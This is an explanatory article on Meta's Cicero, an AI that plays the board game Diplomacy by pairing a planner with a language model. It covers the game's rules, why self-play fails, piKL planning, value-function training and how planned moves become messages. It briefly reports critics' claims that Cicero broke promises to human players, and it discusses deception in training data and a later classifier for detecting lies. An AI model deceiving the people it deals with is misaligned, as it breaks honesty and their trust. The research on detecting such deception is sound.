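# Cicero: Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI and its language model steered by a planner

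## What is Diplomacy, and why does it need a machine that both plans and talks?

Cicero is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances set in Europe before the First World War, and negotiates with its human opponents in ordinary English. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, built it. Meta (2022) announced it on 22 November 2022, the day the journal *Science* put the research paper online and eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero's average score in an online league was more than double that of the people it played.

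Cicero has two main parts. A planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model, a program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text, produces messages that fit those moves.

People still argue about Cicero's honesty and about how it divides work between its language model and its planner. Bakhtin and colleagues described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but critics have pointed to promises it made in games and then broke. The division of work matters because it blurs the line between tool AI, which answers or advises and leaves action to people, and agent AI, which chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Cicero's language model looks like a tool because the planner decides what to do, yet the whole system tries to beat the people it talks to. Most AI agents built since 2022 let the language model decide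 what to do, so Cicero remains the best-known example of a language model steered by a separate planner.

### One turn of the game

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and began selling it in 1959. Seven players each take one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres, can maintain one army or fleet for each centre they own, and wins outright by owning 18. The game has no dice, and all units are equally strong.

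Each turn begins with a period when any two players can talk privately about anything. Then all seven players secretly write one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water.

The support order makes players need each other. If a German army holds Burgundy and France attacks it with one army from Paris, the forces are equal and neither army moves. An English army in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, can support the French attack by staying where it is and adding its strength to France's. The attack then succeeds by two to one, and the German army must retreat. The French player therefore has a reason to write to the English player, and Meta gives such a message as an example of what Cicero can produce: "Hi England! Are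 you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

The English player can agree and give the support. They can also agree and then march into Picardy, next door to Paris, or tell Germany the plan, so that Germany can cancel the support by attacking Belgium from the Ruhr. No rule makes a promise binding, and France learns whether England kept its word only when everyone's orders are revealed. Even a sincere ally has to get the details right. An order to support a move from Paris to Burgundy doesn't help an army that comes from Marseille.

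Spring and autumn turns make up a game year. After the autumn turn, captured centres change owners, and the players add or remove units to match. A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole score. Usually nobody does, and the game ends in an agreed draw or at a fixed date (the end of 1908 in Cicero's league games). Meta's researchers then used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with C centres receives

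C² ÷ (the sum of the squares of all seven players' centres).

If four survivors hold 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres, the squares are 144, 100, 49 and 25, which add up to 318. The leader scores 144/318, or 45%, with only 35% of the centres, and the weakest survivor scores 8%. The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, so the average score is one seventh, or 14.3%. That figure is the baseline for most of the results below.

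*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) compared human games with messages to games of no-press Diplomacy, a variant in which players may not communicate. Players gave about the same share of their support orders to other players' units with private messages (14.4%) as without any messages (14.7%). But only 7.7% of those orders made the difference between success and failure in the silent games, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages and 12.1% in games where all messages were public. People chose which variant to play, so some of the gap may come from differences between the players. Still, we would expect such a gap if the hard part of helping is agreeing on exactly what to do.

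Planning is also difficult because each turn offers so many possible moves. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and the choices for different units multiply. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, put the number of legal actions in a turn at between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴, compared with fewer than 100 in chess. A program cannot list them all, let alone combine them with everything six opponents might do.

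### Why practice against itself is not enough

Cicero's design repeatedly uses a few ideas that are standard in strong game-playing programs. A policy gives a probability for each action a player might take in a position. A value function is a learned estimate of the final score each player can expect from that position. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself so that the ones leading to higher rewards become more likely. Self-play is reinforcement learning against copies of the program, so the program needs no human games to learn from.

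Self-play works extremely well in chess because chess is a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. Every such game has an equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can profit by departing alone. In a balanced game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Suitable self-play algorithms converge to such a policy. If the program has a weakness, its copy learns to exploit it, and further training removes the weakness. The program does not need to have trained against humans, because the guarantee holds against every opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this type, given enough computing power and memory.

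Diplomacy is also zero-sum, since the scores add up to a constant, but it has seven players, and two of them can gain together while a third loses. To do this, they have to pick the same plan. Suppose either ally's army could lead an attack while the other's supports it. Both arrangements work, and each is an equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone. If the allies have learned different arrangements, their attack and support orders won't match.

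Self-play settles on some such convention, but nothing in the procedure steers it towards the one people use. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, found that it could arrive at several incompatible conventions in each game they tried. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which should follow the local custom rather than its own solution, however efficient. Language is the extreme case, because two copies of a program can develop a code that works perfectly between them but will almost certainly not be English.

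Meta's researchers had seen the problem in their own work, even without language. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players. That version keeps the full map and the full range of orders, so the size of the game was evidently not an obstacle. In the seven-player version, however, a single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an older Meta program that had learned from human games, scored 11%, below the 14.3% average. A lone SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%, so DORA was not simply a weak player; each program did well when most of the other players were copies of it.

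In the most telling test, which used no human data, the team trained a second DORA by the same method from a different random starting point, then played one copy of each version against six copies of the other. The lone copy scored 7.5% in one pairing and 3.2% in the other. These low scores suggest that DORA's trouble did not come from some peculiarity of human play.

DORA later played 50 no-press games, each against six people, in a tournament that Bakhtin and colleagues ran for a successor program. It scored 13%, give or take 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. On score alone that is about average, but it is poor for a program that beats top players one against one. Self-play can succeed with more than two players, as it has in six-player poker, where it produced superhuman play. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that poker may be an exception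 because it gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

A program for Diplomacy therefore has to learn from people, but copying them is not enough. The case for combining a language model with a planner is that each lacks an ability the other has. A language model trained in the ordinary way on human messages learns to write what players tend to write, including bad proposals, and has no separate way to determine which plan would win. A planner can compare plans, but without language it cannot send England a request for support from its army in Belgium.

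### Programs before Cicero

Programmers tried to build Diplomacy players long before computers were good enough at either planning or talking. Danny Loeb, who surveyed the early efforts in 1995, mentions "Computer Diplomacy", a program sold by the publisher Avalon Hill in 1982 that could run a game but could barely play. He also mentions a negotiating player that a group at the Hebrew University developed over three years and presented in 1989. The early negotiating programs relied on hand-written rules and usually communicated through a fixed menu of proposals, such as an alliance, a peace treaty or a particular order.

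It is hard to say how good these programs were. Kraus and Lehmann (1995), in *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent*, reported that their program Diplomat "consistently played better than human players". But Kramár and colleagues judged in 2022 that rule-based programs had mostly played far worse than people, with or without communication. The results of two competitions, held in 2017 and 2018, favour the second view. *The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy* (De Jonge and colleagues, 2018) reports that no entrant's negotiation algorithm significantly improved on a baseline that did not negotiate.

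Researchers made progress by removing negotiation from the game. Paquette and colleagues collected more than 150,000 human games and trained a neural network, DipNet, to predict the orders that people gave. A single DipNet playing six copies of Albert, the best rule-based program of the day, won 29% of its games outright, while a single Albert playing six DipNets won 6%. Further training through self-play did not raise DipNet's overall rating, but it did change how the program cooperated. DipNet supported other players' units more often than before, but the share of that support which made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%, an early sign of the problem DORA would later have. A year later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more success with reinforcement learning. Their programs, described in Anthony, Eccles and colleagues' *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best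 Response Policy Iteration* (2020), beat the previous best.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced SearchBot, Meta's first Diplomacy program, which added a short search to imitation of human play. SearchBot used a policy learned from human games to propose plausible orders for every player, looked for an equilibrium among those orders for the current turn only, and assumed that everyone would play like typical humans afterwards. Over 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website, its average score was 26.6%, and it ranked 17th of 901 no-press players. Searching just one turn greatly improved on imitation alone. DipNet, which only imitated, scored 0.8% when it played alone against six SearchBots.

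DORA followed in 2021, with no human data and the results described above. Starting self-play from a human-like policy instead of from scratch helped only partly, because the program drifted away from human play during training. To keep the program close to human play throughout, Meta's researchers turned to piKL, a planning method that penalises a policy for departing from what people tend to do. They used an extended version of piKL to train Diplodocus, the successor program for which they had organised the tournament. Its better-placed version came first, with an average of 27% over 50 games. The margins of error were too wide to show that it was stronger than the best humans in the field, but three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which program was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. All three also picked a version of Diplodocus as the program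 they would most like to cooperate with.

Bakhtin and colleagues published those results in October 2022, while Cicero was already playing in its league. Diplodocus could propose an alliance only through its moves, which other players might not recognize as a proposal. Cicero uses the same family of planning methods, but its predictions of what people will do, and therefore its choice of moves, also depend on what they have said.

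## How does Cicero choose its moves?

Cicero's planner estimates what the other six players will do this turn, then chooses the orders that should do best against them. It starts with a prediction learned from human games that takes into account the players' messages to Cicero. It adjusts that prediction for each rival's self-interest and combines the six results into a joint forecast. The planner works through only the current turn, and a value function estimates the final scores from the resulting position.

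The planner repeats this process every time Cicero sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn Cicero plays the last orders it settled on. Turns in the league lasted only five minutes. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports that producing one message took 10 to 30 seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. To keep up, Cicero used a separate machine for each of its six conversations and another to update its orders.

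### What people would probably do

The prediction from human games comes from the anchor policy. Meta's researchers built it by taking a language model trained on Diplomacy messages and training it further to write orders. The model reads a text description of the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, then gives a probability for each action, meaning a complete set of orders for one player's units. Cicero cannot see messages between other players, so the team trained the model to predict all seven players' orders from one player's viewpoint, using only the messages that player had sent or received.

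A player has far too many legal actions to compare, so the planner first makes a shortlist. It samples 30 actions for each player from the anchor policy. Sampling from this model is slow and would miss strong moves that people rarely play, so the planner also samples up to 1,024 actions from a faster model, which was trained through self-play and doesn't take messages as input. It keeps the 30 that are most likely under the faster model. The planner then ranks all 60 actions by their probability under the anchor policy and considers only the top 35, so it may miss a strong move that the anchor policy rates as very unlikely.

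The planner does not rely on the anchor policy alone, because a model that only imitates people is easy to fool. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the program plays England and has made an opening that normally leads to carrying an army by sea to Norway. The imitation model gives that convoy a probability of about 94%. Russia, which would much rather see the army go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England never agreed to this, but the model now gives a convoy to Belgium a probability of 85%.

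The researchers explain that people rarely write such a message unless there has been an agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move, so the two appear together in the training data. The model learns this pattern but not the reason for it, so a rival can exploit it by sending thanks when there was no agreement. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes the same trick with a unit in Paris. A rival writes that they are glad Cicero agreed to move the unit out, and a program that only imitates might move it even if that is a blunder.

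### Adding self-interest

Cicero's answer to this problem is piKL, which assumes that players behave roughly as people usually do in their situation but lean towards actions that raise their score. For each player i, it looks for the policy that maximises

U(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone else. The term u is the player's expected final score if they all follow those policies, according to the value function. τᵢ is the anchor policy for that player. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

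D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) = the sum, over all actions a, of πᵢ(a) × ln(πᵢ(a) ÷ τᵢ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as πᵢ puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under the anchor policy. The anchor strength λ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. A player with a very large λ follows the anchor policy almost exactly, while one with a λ close to zero pursues the highest score and ignores the anchor policy.

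If the other players' policies stay fixed, a short formula gives the best policy under this trade-off. The probability of each action a is proportional to

τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a) ÷ λ),

where Q(a) is the expected score from playing a against the current forecast of the others, and exp is the exponential function. The planner calculates this product for every action on the shortlist and divides each by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

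Suppose England has promised Cicero to withdraw a fleet. Based on the messages, the anchor policy gives "withdraw" a probability of 0.9 and "attack" a probability of 0.1. The value function puts England's expected score at 0.14 if it withdraws and 0.16 if it attacks. With λ at 0.01, the advantage of attacking divided by λ is 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, and exp(2) is about 7.4. The weights are therefore 0.9 for withdrawing and 0.1 × 7.4 = 0.74 for attacking, which gives attack a probability of 45%. With λ at 0.3, the same advantage raises the probability of attack only to about 11%. With λ at 0.001, it rises to nearly 100% despite the promise.

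We can check that 45% is the best compromise at λ = 0.01 by subtracting each policy's divergence penalty from its expected score. The anchor policy has no penalty, so its result is its expected score of 0.142. Always attacking has an expected score of 0.16 and a penalty of 0.023, which gives 0.137. The 45% mixture has an expected score of 0.149 and a penalty of 0.004, which gives 0.145, higher than either.

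The example holds the values fixed, but in a real game they depend on what the other side does. If Cicero expects an attack and guards against it, attacking might be worth only 0.13 to England. At λ = 0.01 the probability of an attack would then fall to about 4%, and Cicero would no longer need the guard. piKL handles this by going round many times. In each round it recalculates every player's policy against the current forecast of the others, then averages the result into that forecast. The new policy counts for half of the average in round 2 and a hundredth of it in round 100, so the swings die down. (Cicero's version also adds to λ a small term that shrinks from round to round, but Brown and colleagues found that leaving it out made little difference.)

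Jacob and colleagues, who introduced piKL, proved that this procedure converges to an equilibrium in which no player can do better by changing only their own policy, after counting the penalty for departing from the anchor. If the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, an older idea from economics in which players make mistakes, but worse ones less often. piKL adds knowledge of which actions people tend to choose.

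Jacob and colleagues tested whether real people behave as piKL predicts, using 226 no-press games that the model had not seen in training. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation. It also played much better, scoring 1.4 times as much as the imitation policy in games against six copies of that policy. With λ at 0.001, it beat a search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. DORA, the program trained without human data, predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

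Brown and colleagues cite this work for the claim that piKL models strong human players better than imitation does, in Diplomacy among other games. This slightly overstates the findings. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to an imitation model improved its predictions in chess and Go. For chess players rated around 1,900, for example, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Diplomacy, they found no clear improvement in accuracy, though search made the model play much better at the same accuracy. The Diplomacy games also had no messages, so the test could not show whether piKL helps when rivals write misleading ones.

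### Not knowing what kind of player one faces

Cicero uses a variant called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which draws a new λ for each player in each round. Using a single λ would assume that everyone is equally ready to depart from what the conversation suggests. Each value of λ represents a type of player. A player with a high λ does roughly what people in that conversation would do, while a player with a low λ chooses moves mainly by their expected value. Cicero doesn't know which type it faces, so its forecast blends the behavior of the different types.

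Cicero drew from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, each about three times the one before. In the example of England's promise, with the values still fixed, these six together give attack a probability of about 47%, compared with 10% under the anchor policy alone. Cicero is therefore quite wary of a promise that England would profit from breaking, but still gives it some weight.

When one action's expected score exceeds another's by λ, the odds that a player chooses it over the other are about 2.7 times what the anchor policy suggests. Brown and colleagues had the impression that people pay less attention to small differences when a position is very uncertain, so they scaled λ with the uncertainty, roughly doubling it when the possible values varied by twice the usual amount. They also multiplied λ by 10 on the first turn, because human players open the game in many different ways and they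 wanted both Cicero's forecasts and its own openings to have similar variety.

### Six private conversations

DiL-piKL can in principle handle all seven players at once, and Diplodocus used it that way in no-press games. When players can send private messages, however, a single calculation for all seven would let them react to conversations they haven't seen. For example, if Cicero is playing Italy and privately discusses a move to Venice with Austria, the calculation would let France adjust to that plan.

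Cicero runs DiL-piKL six times, once with each rival. In the run for Austria, for example, the anchor policies for both players reflect only the messages between Cicero and Austria. Each run has 256 rounds. In every round, the planner picks an action for Cicero and one for Austria, then fills in the other five players' orders using the faster model that reads no messages. The value function scores the resulting position, and the planner updates both policies. The run gives Cicero a forecast of Austria's orders and a model of what Austria would expect of Cicero.

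Cicero now has six forecasts, but it cannot treat them as independent because its rivals have also been talking to each other. Brown and colleagues give the example of a German army that will support a French attack on either the Ruhr or Munich. Cicero doesn't know which target they have agreed on, but it should expect the support to match the attack. If Cicero forecast each country's move separately, and each country was equally likely to choose either target, the predicted support and attack would fail to match half the time.

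To restore the connection, the planner draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate forecasts and weights each one using the faster model, which has learned how players' orders go together. The weight is the probability this model gives the whole combination, divided by the probability the combination would have if each player chose independently. Combinations whose orders fit together therefore count for more.

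Suppose, using invented numbers, that the faster model gives 45% to France and Germany both choosing Munich, 45% to both choosing the Ruhr, and 5% to each of the two mismatches. If the two countries chose independently, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 25%. The matching pairs therefore get a weight of 45 ÷ 25 = 1.8, and the mismatches get 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2. Now suppose that Cicero's conversation with France has raised its forecast that France will attack Munich to 80%, while its forecast for Germany is still 50%. After weighting, the two countries match in 90% of cases, and the conversation with France has also raised the probability that Germany supports an attack on Munich from 50% to 74%.

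The method still depends on the faster model's general estimate of which players cooperate with each other. That model takes the board and recent orders as input, so it can detect a familiar alliance from two players' moves, but not an agreement that has had no effect on the board and that neither player has mentioned to Cicero.

### Choosing the orders

With the joint forecast in hand, Cicero chooses the action a with the highest value of

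u(a, π₋ᵢ) + 0.003 × ln τᵢ(a).

The first term is Cicero's expected score from the action against the moves it forecasts for the other players. The second is a small penalty for actions that a person in Cicero's place would be unlikely to choose after these conversations. The logarithm is zero for an action with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the action becomes less likely. Cicero plays the highest-scoring action rather than choosing randomly among several, which makes it easier to keep its messages consistent with its moves.

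If one action is nine times less likely than another given the dialogue, its penalty is larger by 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066. Cicero still prefers the less likely action if it adds more than that to the expected score. This threshold is less than 5% of the average player's score of 0.143. In England's position in the earlier example, Cicero would gain 0.02 by attacking, about three times the threshold, so it would attack. If the gain were only 0.005, it would withdraw. The dialogue therefore has a weak effect on Cicero's own moves and matters mostly when actions have similar expected scores, which affects how far other players could rely on its promises.

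Bakhtin and colleagues used a weaker anchor here than in most of the forecasts. They wanted the dialogue to strongly influence what Cicero expected of others, while leaving Cicero free to depart from the most human-like move when that move was poor. In their no-press work on Diplodocus, they describe the same combination, in which the program models players with a range of λ values and itself plays with a low one. The forecasts account for the fact that the other players don't know how calculating their opponent is.

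A seemingly simpler alternative to piKL is to choose the best reply to the anchor policy. The Diplodocus researchers tried something close to this with BRBot, which they trained to get the highest possible score against imitations of human players. In games among a varied population of programs, BRBot averaged 18%, while the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. Their explanation is that an imitation model makes bad mistakes more often than people do, so a program that learns to exploit those mistakes does worse against real opponents than against the imitations. The difference was smaller in the human tournament, where BRBot averaged 23% and the two Diplodocus versions averaged 26% and 27%, well within the margin of error.

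The choice rule suggests that planning protects Cicero much better against deceptions that would lower its expected score a lot than against those that would lower it only slightly. This is a more modest claim than that of Brown and colleagues, who write that planning "eliminates this weakness". Suppose that, after Russia's false thanks, the anchor policy gives 85% to the convoy to Belgium and 10% to Norway. Cicero would still sail to Norway if that were worth at least 0.0064 more in expected score than the convoy. If the difference were smaller, the message could still change Cicero's decision.

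### How a reply changes the plan

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the whole process with a position in which Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would benefit from stopping. Cicero has just proposed a truce that would let England concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers changed only England's answer.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for the French fleet going back to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw to the North Sea. It moves its fleet back as agreed and begins to move its armies away from the coast. If England answers that it cannot trust France after so much fighting, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, so it sends the fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend.

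England can also try to exploit the offer by promising to leave the Channel only if Cicero moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. An imitation model might well accept such a friendly exchange. The planner calculates that giving up both positions would leave Cicero too exposed, so Cicero moves the fleet back but keeps the armies where they can defend. The researchers chose this position to illustrate the mechanism, so it isn't evidence of how often Cicero interpreted replies correctly.

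Cicero predicts a player's moves by considering what people tend to do after similar conversations and whether this player would gain by doing something else. It doesn't separately decide whether a message is a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) later used Cicero's value function to build an explicit test for deceptive proposals. The test calculates how attractive a proposal would be if the proposer kept their word, how much the listener would lose by following it if the proposer did something else, and how much the proposer would gain from the listener's compliance. A classifier combines these numbers with the wording of the message.

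The researchers tested the classifier on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the players had marked as their own lies. About 95% of the messages it flagged were lies. A general-purpose language model, asked to judge the messages directly, flagged nearly half of them. The result suggests that Cicero's value function contains useful information about when an offer is too good to be true, though Cicero uses that information only indirectly.

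### Learning what a position is worth

Everything above relies on the value function. If its estimate of a position is wrong, piKL's estimate of what rivals want will be wrong too, and Cicero will choose bad moves. The simplest way to train it would be on the final results of human games. The team had about 100,000 of these, but a final result is a very noisy guide to the value of a position several game years earlier. A player in a strong position in 1903 may have lost because of a blunder in 1906.

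Self-play can supply as many games as the computers can run. To keep the program from drifting away from human play, the researchers used a form of piKL during training, as they had with Diplodocus, and kept the anchor policy fixed throughout.

The researchers left messages out of self-play because having seven copies of the program write to each other in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation. The program sees only the board and the recent orders during these games.

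Players in such games could easily lose the ability to cooperate. If the program predicts each country's orders separately, it will often send the French attack and the German support described earlier to different places, and alliances will look less valuable than they are among people who can talk. The team avoided this by training a joint anchor policy, which gives a probability to each combination of orders by all seven players. In the human games, players who had made a private agreement usually gave orders that matched. A model that learns which orders occur together will reproduce much of that matching without seeing the messages behind it.

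The corresponding version of piKL is Correlated and Shared piKL, or CoShar piKL. It gives each combination of orders a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(the sum of all players' Q values ÷ λ),

where a is now the full combination and τ is the joint anchor policy. Each player's Q value is still the expected score from that player's own part of the combination. Better actions become more likely, but the link between the French attack and the German support remains.

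Calculating this exactly is impossible in practice, because 35 actions for each of seven players make about 64 billion combinations per turn. The researchers used an approximation that takes one small step towards the improved policy each time, rather than working out the full equilibrium in every position. The approximation samples combinations as if the players chose independently, then weights them by how well they fit the joint anchor policy, much as the planner does when recombining its forecasts. The program plays a combination drawn from the result, moves to the next position and continues. Meanwhile, further training adjusts the value function towards the expected scores under the improved policy and adjusts the faster model, which proposes orders, towards that policy.

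Brown and colleagues tested whether the joint approach made a difference by having a program play with different value functions against six programs that imitated people and coordinated their orders. It averaged 55% with Cicero's value function and 47% with one from Diplodocus's training method, which treats each player's choices as independent. Two value functions based on imitation alone gave 45% and 46%. Almost all of the benefit of self-play in this test therefore came from accounting for coordination.

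Against a population of programs that chose their moves independently, the order was reversed, with Cicero's value function averaging 22% and the Diplodocus version 26%. We would expect this if Cicero's training had taught it to count on alliances, because it would then overrate positions that need cooperation when nobody is cooperating. The first test seems more relevant to Cicero's league games because human players do talk, although the opponents in that test were imitations of people.

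### Talk counts only for this turn

Because the value function was trained without messages, it gives the same estimate to two positions that differ only in what the players have said. Suppose Cicero can capture a centre either by misleading Austria or with Austria's consent. If the orders and the resulting board are the same, the estimated score is the same, even though Austria is furious in the first case and grateful in the second. The value function can account for some of the consequences of attacking an ally, because the attack appears in the record of recent orders, but its input doesn't include what the attacker promised beforehand.

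Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero reasons about dialogue only through its effect on the players' actions in the current turn, and that it does not model how its messages might change a relationship over the rest of the game. On the following turn, the anchor policy takes the earlier conversation as input, so an angry message from Austria can change Cicero's forecast once it has arrived. But the planner doesn't account for that anger in advance when it chooses a move.

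The planner described in the research paper has no step that compares the future value of Austria's goodwill with the value of a centre today. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's announcement, which says that Cicero can work out that it will need a certain player's support later in the game and then "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Cicero could still write a message about a long alliance, because its language model had learned from such messages written by people. It could also choose moves that tend to lead to friendly positions.

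## How does a chosen move become a message?

The planner produces orders, such as moving an army from Vienna to Bohemia, and the dialogue model has to turn them into a message that another player, such as Italy, will want to answer. An intent connects the planner to the dialogue model by listing the moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. The dialogue model takes the intent as input, along with the board and the conversation, and writes several candidate messages. Message filters then discard those that look mistaken or unwise.

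Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves its sender and recipient would most likely make, this turn and over the next few, if neither wrote anything more. An intent doesn't specify a tone, a question to ask or a fact to hold back. The researchers considered richer intents, which could set the tone or cover a third player's moves, but these would have been harder to extract from human messages and for the planner to choose.

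### A language model with a place for the plan

Meta's researchers started with R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which had learned from internet text by repairing damaged passages. They trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net, the site that later hosted Cicero's league. The model learned to estimate

p(y | x, z),

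the probability of a message y given its intent z and everything else in the input, x. Training adjusts the model so that it gives the messages people actually wrote as high a probability as possible.

The input x is text containing the sender's conversations with all six other players, the position of every unit, recent orders and the time since the last message. It cannot exceed 2,048 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes. Cicero's developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, said this usually left room for only a few turns of conversation. A promise made early in a game would therefore drop out of the input long before the game ended.

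Bakhtin and colleagues wanted the model to write like a good player rather than an average one, so they trained it on messages labeled with the sender's skill rating, from 1 to 5. In play, they always set the rating to 5, roughly the top 20% of players. For Cicero's first message of a game, they also added two messages by Diplomacy experts to the conversation history, as if Cicero had already sent them to other players. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs, people preferred the messages produced with these examples 73% of the time.

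None of this gives the model the best plan for a particular board. Alexander Miller, a member of the team, said in the SuperDataScience interview *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023) that a language model trained only on Diplomacy messages sounds right but proposes impossible things. For example, it might suggest convoying a fleet, though only armies can be convoyed. If the input contains a legal plan, the model can describe it without working out the rules.

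### What were the players planning?

To train the model this way, the researchers needed an intent for every message. The archive recorded players' messages and the orders they gave at the end of the turn, but not what they were planning when they wrote.

The final orders are a poor substitute because plans change. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which England asks France whether the English fleet in the North Sea should support France's army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. Both players' final orders concern Holland, so labelling England's first message with them would have taught the model to offer help in Belgium when the plan was to attack Holland.

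Lies in the training games would do more damage, because they could make Cicero dishonest as well as inaccurate. Suppose England promises to support France into Burgundy while planning to march into Picardy. If the message is labeled with the order England actually gave, the dialogue model learns to promise support when it plans to march into Picardy. If the label is support for Burgundy, the model learns to offer support that it means to give.

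The researchers produced the labels with an action-prediction model, a close relative of the anchor policy, which takes a conversation and predicts the orders that will follow. To keep lies out of this model's training data, they gave each turn a "lie score". An earlier dialogue model, which did not use intents, estimated how likely someone was to open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". For a turn with conversation D that leads to a new position s, the score is

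L = the maximum, over all pairs of players i and j, of the sum of P(m | s, D) over all the complaints m on a list,

where P(m | s, D) is the probability that player i would send complaint m to player j. After England's march into Picardy, a complaint from France to England would be quite likely, so that turn would get a high score. The researchers removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

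The lie score cannot distinguish a lie from an honest change of plan, since France might complain about either. This hardly matters for labelling, because in both cases the final orders do not reliably show what the message meant.

To label a message with the action-prediction model, the researchers cut off the model's input after that message, so later changes of plan could not affect the result. They then added two invented messages, in which each player told the other "I've entered those orders." People usually write this after reaching an agreement, so the model predicted what both players would do if they accepted the proposal. This method deliberately uses the weakness that Russia exploited with its false thanks.

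To test the labels, team members wrote down by hand the orders mentioned in each of 194 messages. For example, they labeled "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" with the order for the army in Munich to move to Burgundy. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a basic action-prediction model included the right orders for 77% of the messages. The figure rose to 87% when they built the model from one that had already learned to write Diplomacy messages, to 93% when they added the invented agreements, and to 97% when they also removed the turns with high lie scores.

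The test is small, so the last step represents only about eight messages. The test also covers only the orders that a message mentions, while an intent includes orders for all of both players' units. Still, the labels were accurate enough to be useful, since the dialogue model predicted human messages better with them than without them.

### From a plan to a draft

In one example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero is playing Austria and has asked Italy to support its army's move from Vienna into Bohemia. Italy asks whether Austria could support an Italian move into Bulgaria in return. Cicero runs its planner again in response to this message.

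Before planning, Cicero uses a second model to predict which moves a human player's next message would be about. It samples one action from this model for itself and one for Italy and adds them to the shortlists, so that the planner considers at least one move that suits the conversation. Its developers, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, explained that Cicero can also take up a suggestion it would not otherwise have considered, if the planner rates it as a good move.

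The planner then chooses the action Cicero would play if the turn ended now, which becomes Cicero's half of the intent. The other half is an action for Italy. Cicero looks for the move it would most like Italy to make, among those Italy might plausibly agree to. It doesn't just use the move it thinks Italy is most likely to make, because a message that only predicts Italy's behavior would do nothing to change it.

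Bakhtin and colleagues count an action as plausible if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely action. An action has to pass this test under both the planner's forecast for Italy and the model of what people would write about. From the actions that pass, Cicero picks the one that gives it the highest expected score. If none passes, it uses the action people would be most likely to write about.

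Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner's forecast gives Italy's army in Tyrolia a 50% chance of holding, a 30% chance of supporting the attack on Bohemia and a 15% chance of leaving for Piedmont. The cut-off is 5%, so all three moves pass. The model of human messages gives them 30%, 40% and 2%, which puts the cut-off at 4% and rules out Piedmont. If Cicero's expected score is 0.17 when Italy holds and 0.20 when Italy supports the attack, Cicero will ask for support, even though holding is more likely in the planner's forecast.

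The forecast reflects both Italy's interests and human habits, so many of Cicero's proposals will be good for both sides. But Cicero can also propose a move that is good for Austria and somewhat bad for Italy, as long as human players in Italy's position often agree to it.

An intent also includes moves for the next turn or two, but the planner doesn't choose them. To save time, Cicero fills them in with the model that predicts what people write about, taking the planned moves for the current turn as given. Cicero's messages about what it will do next year therefore describe what a human player might have in mind rather than moves found by search.

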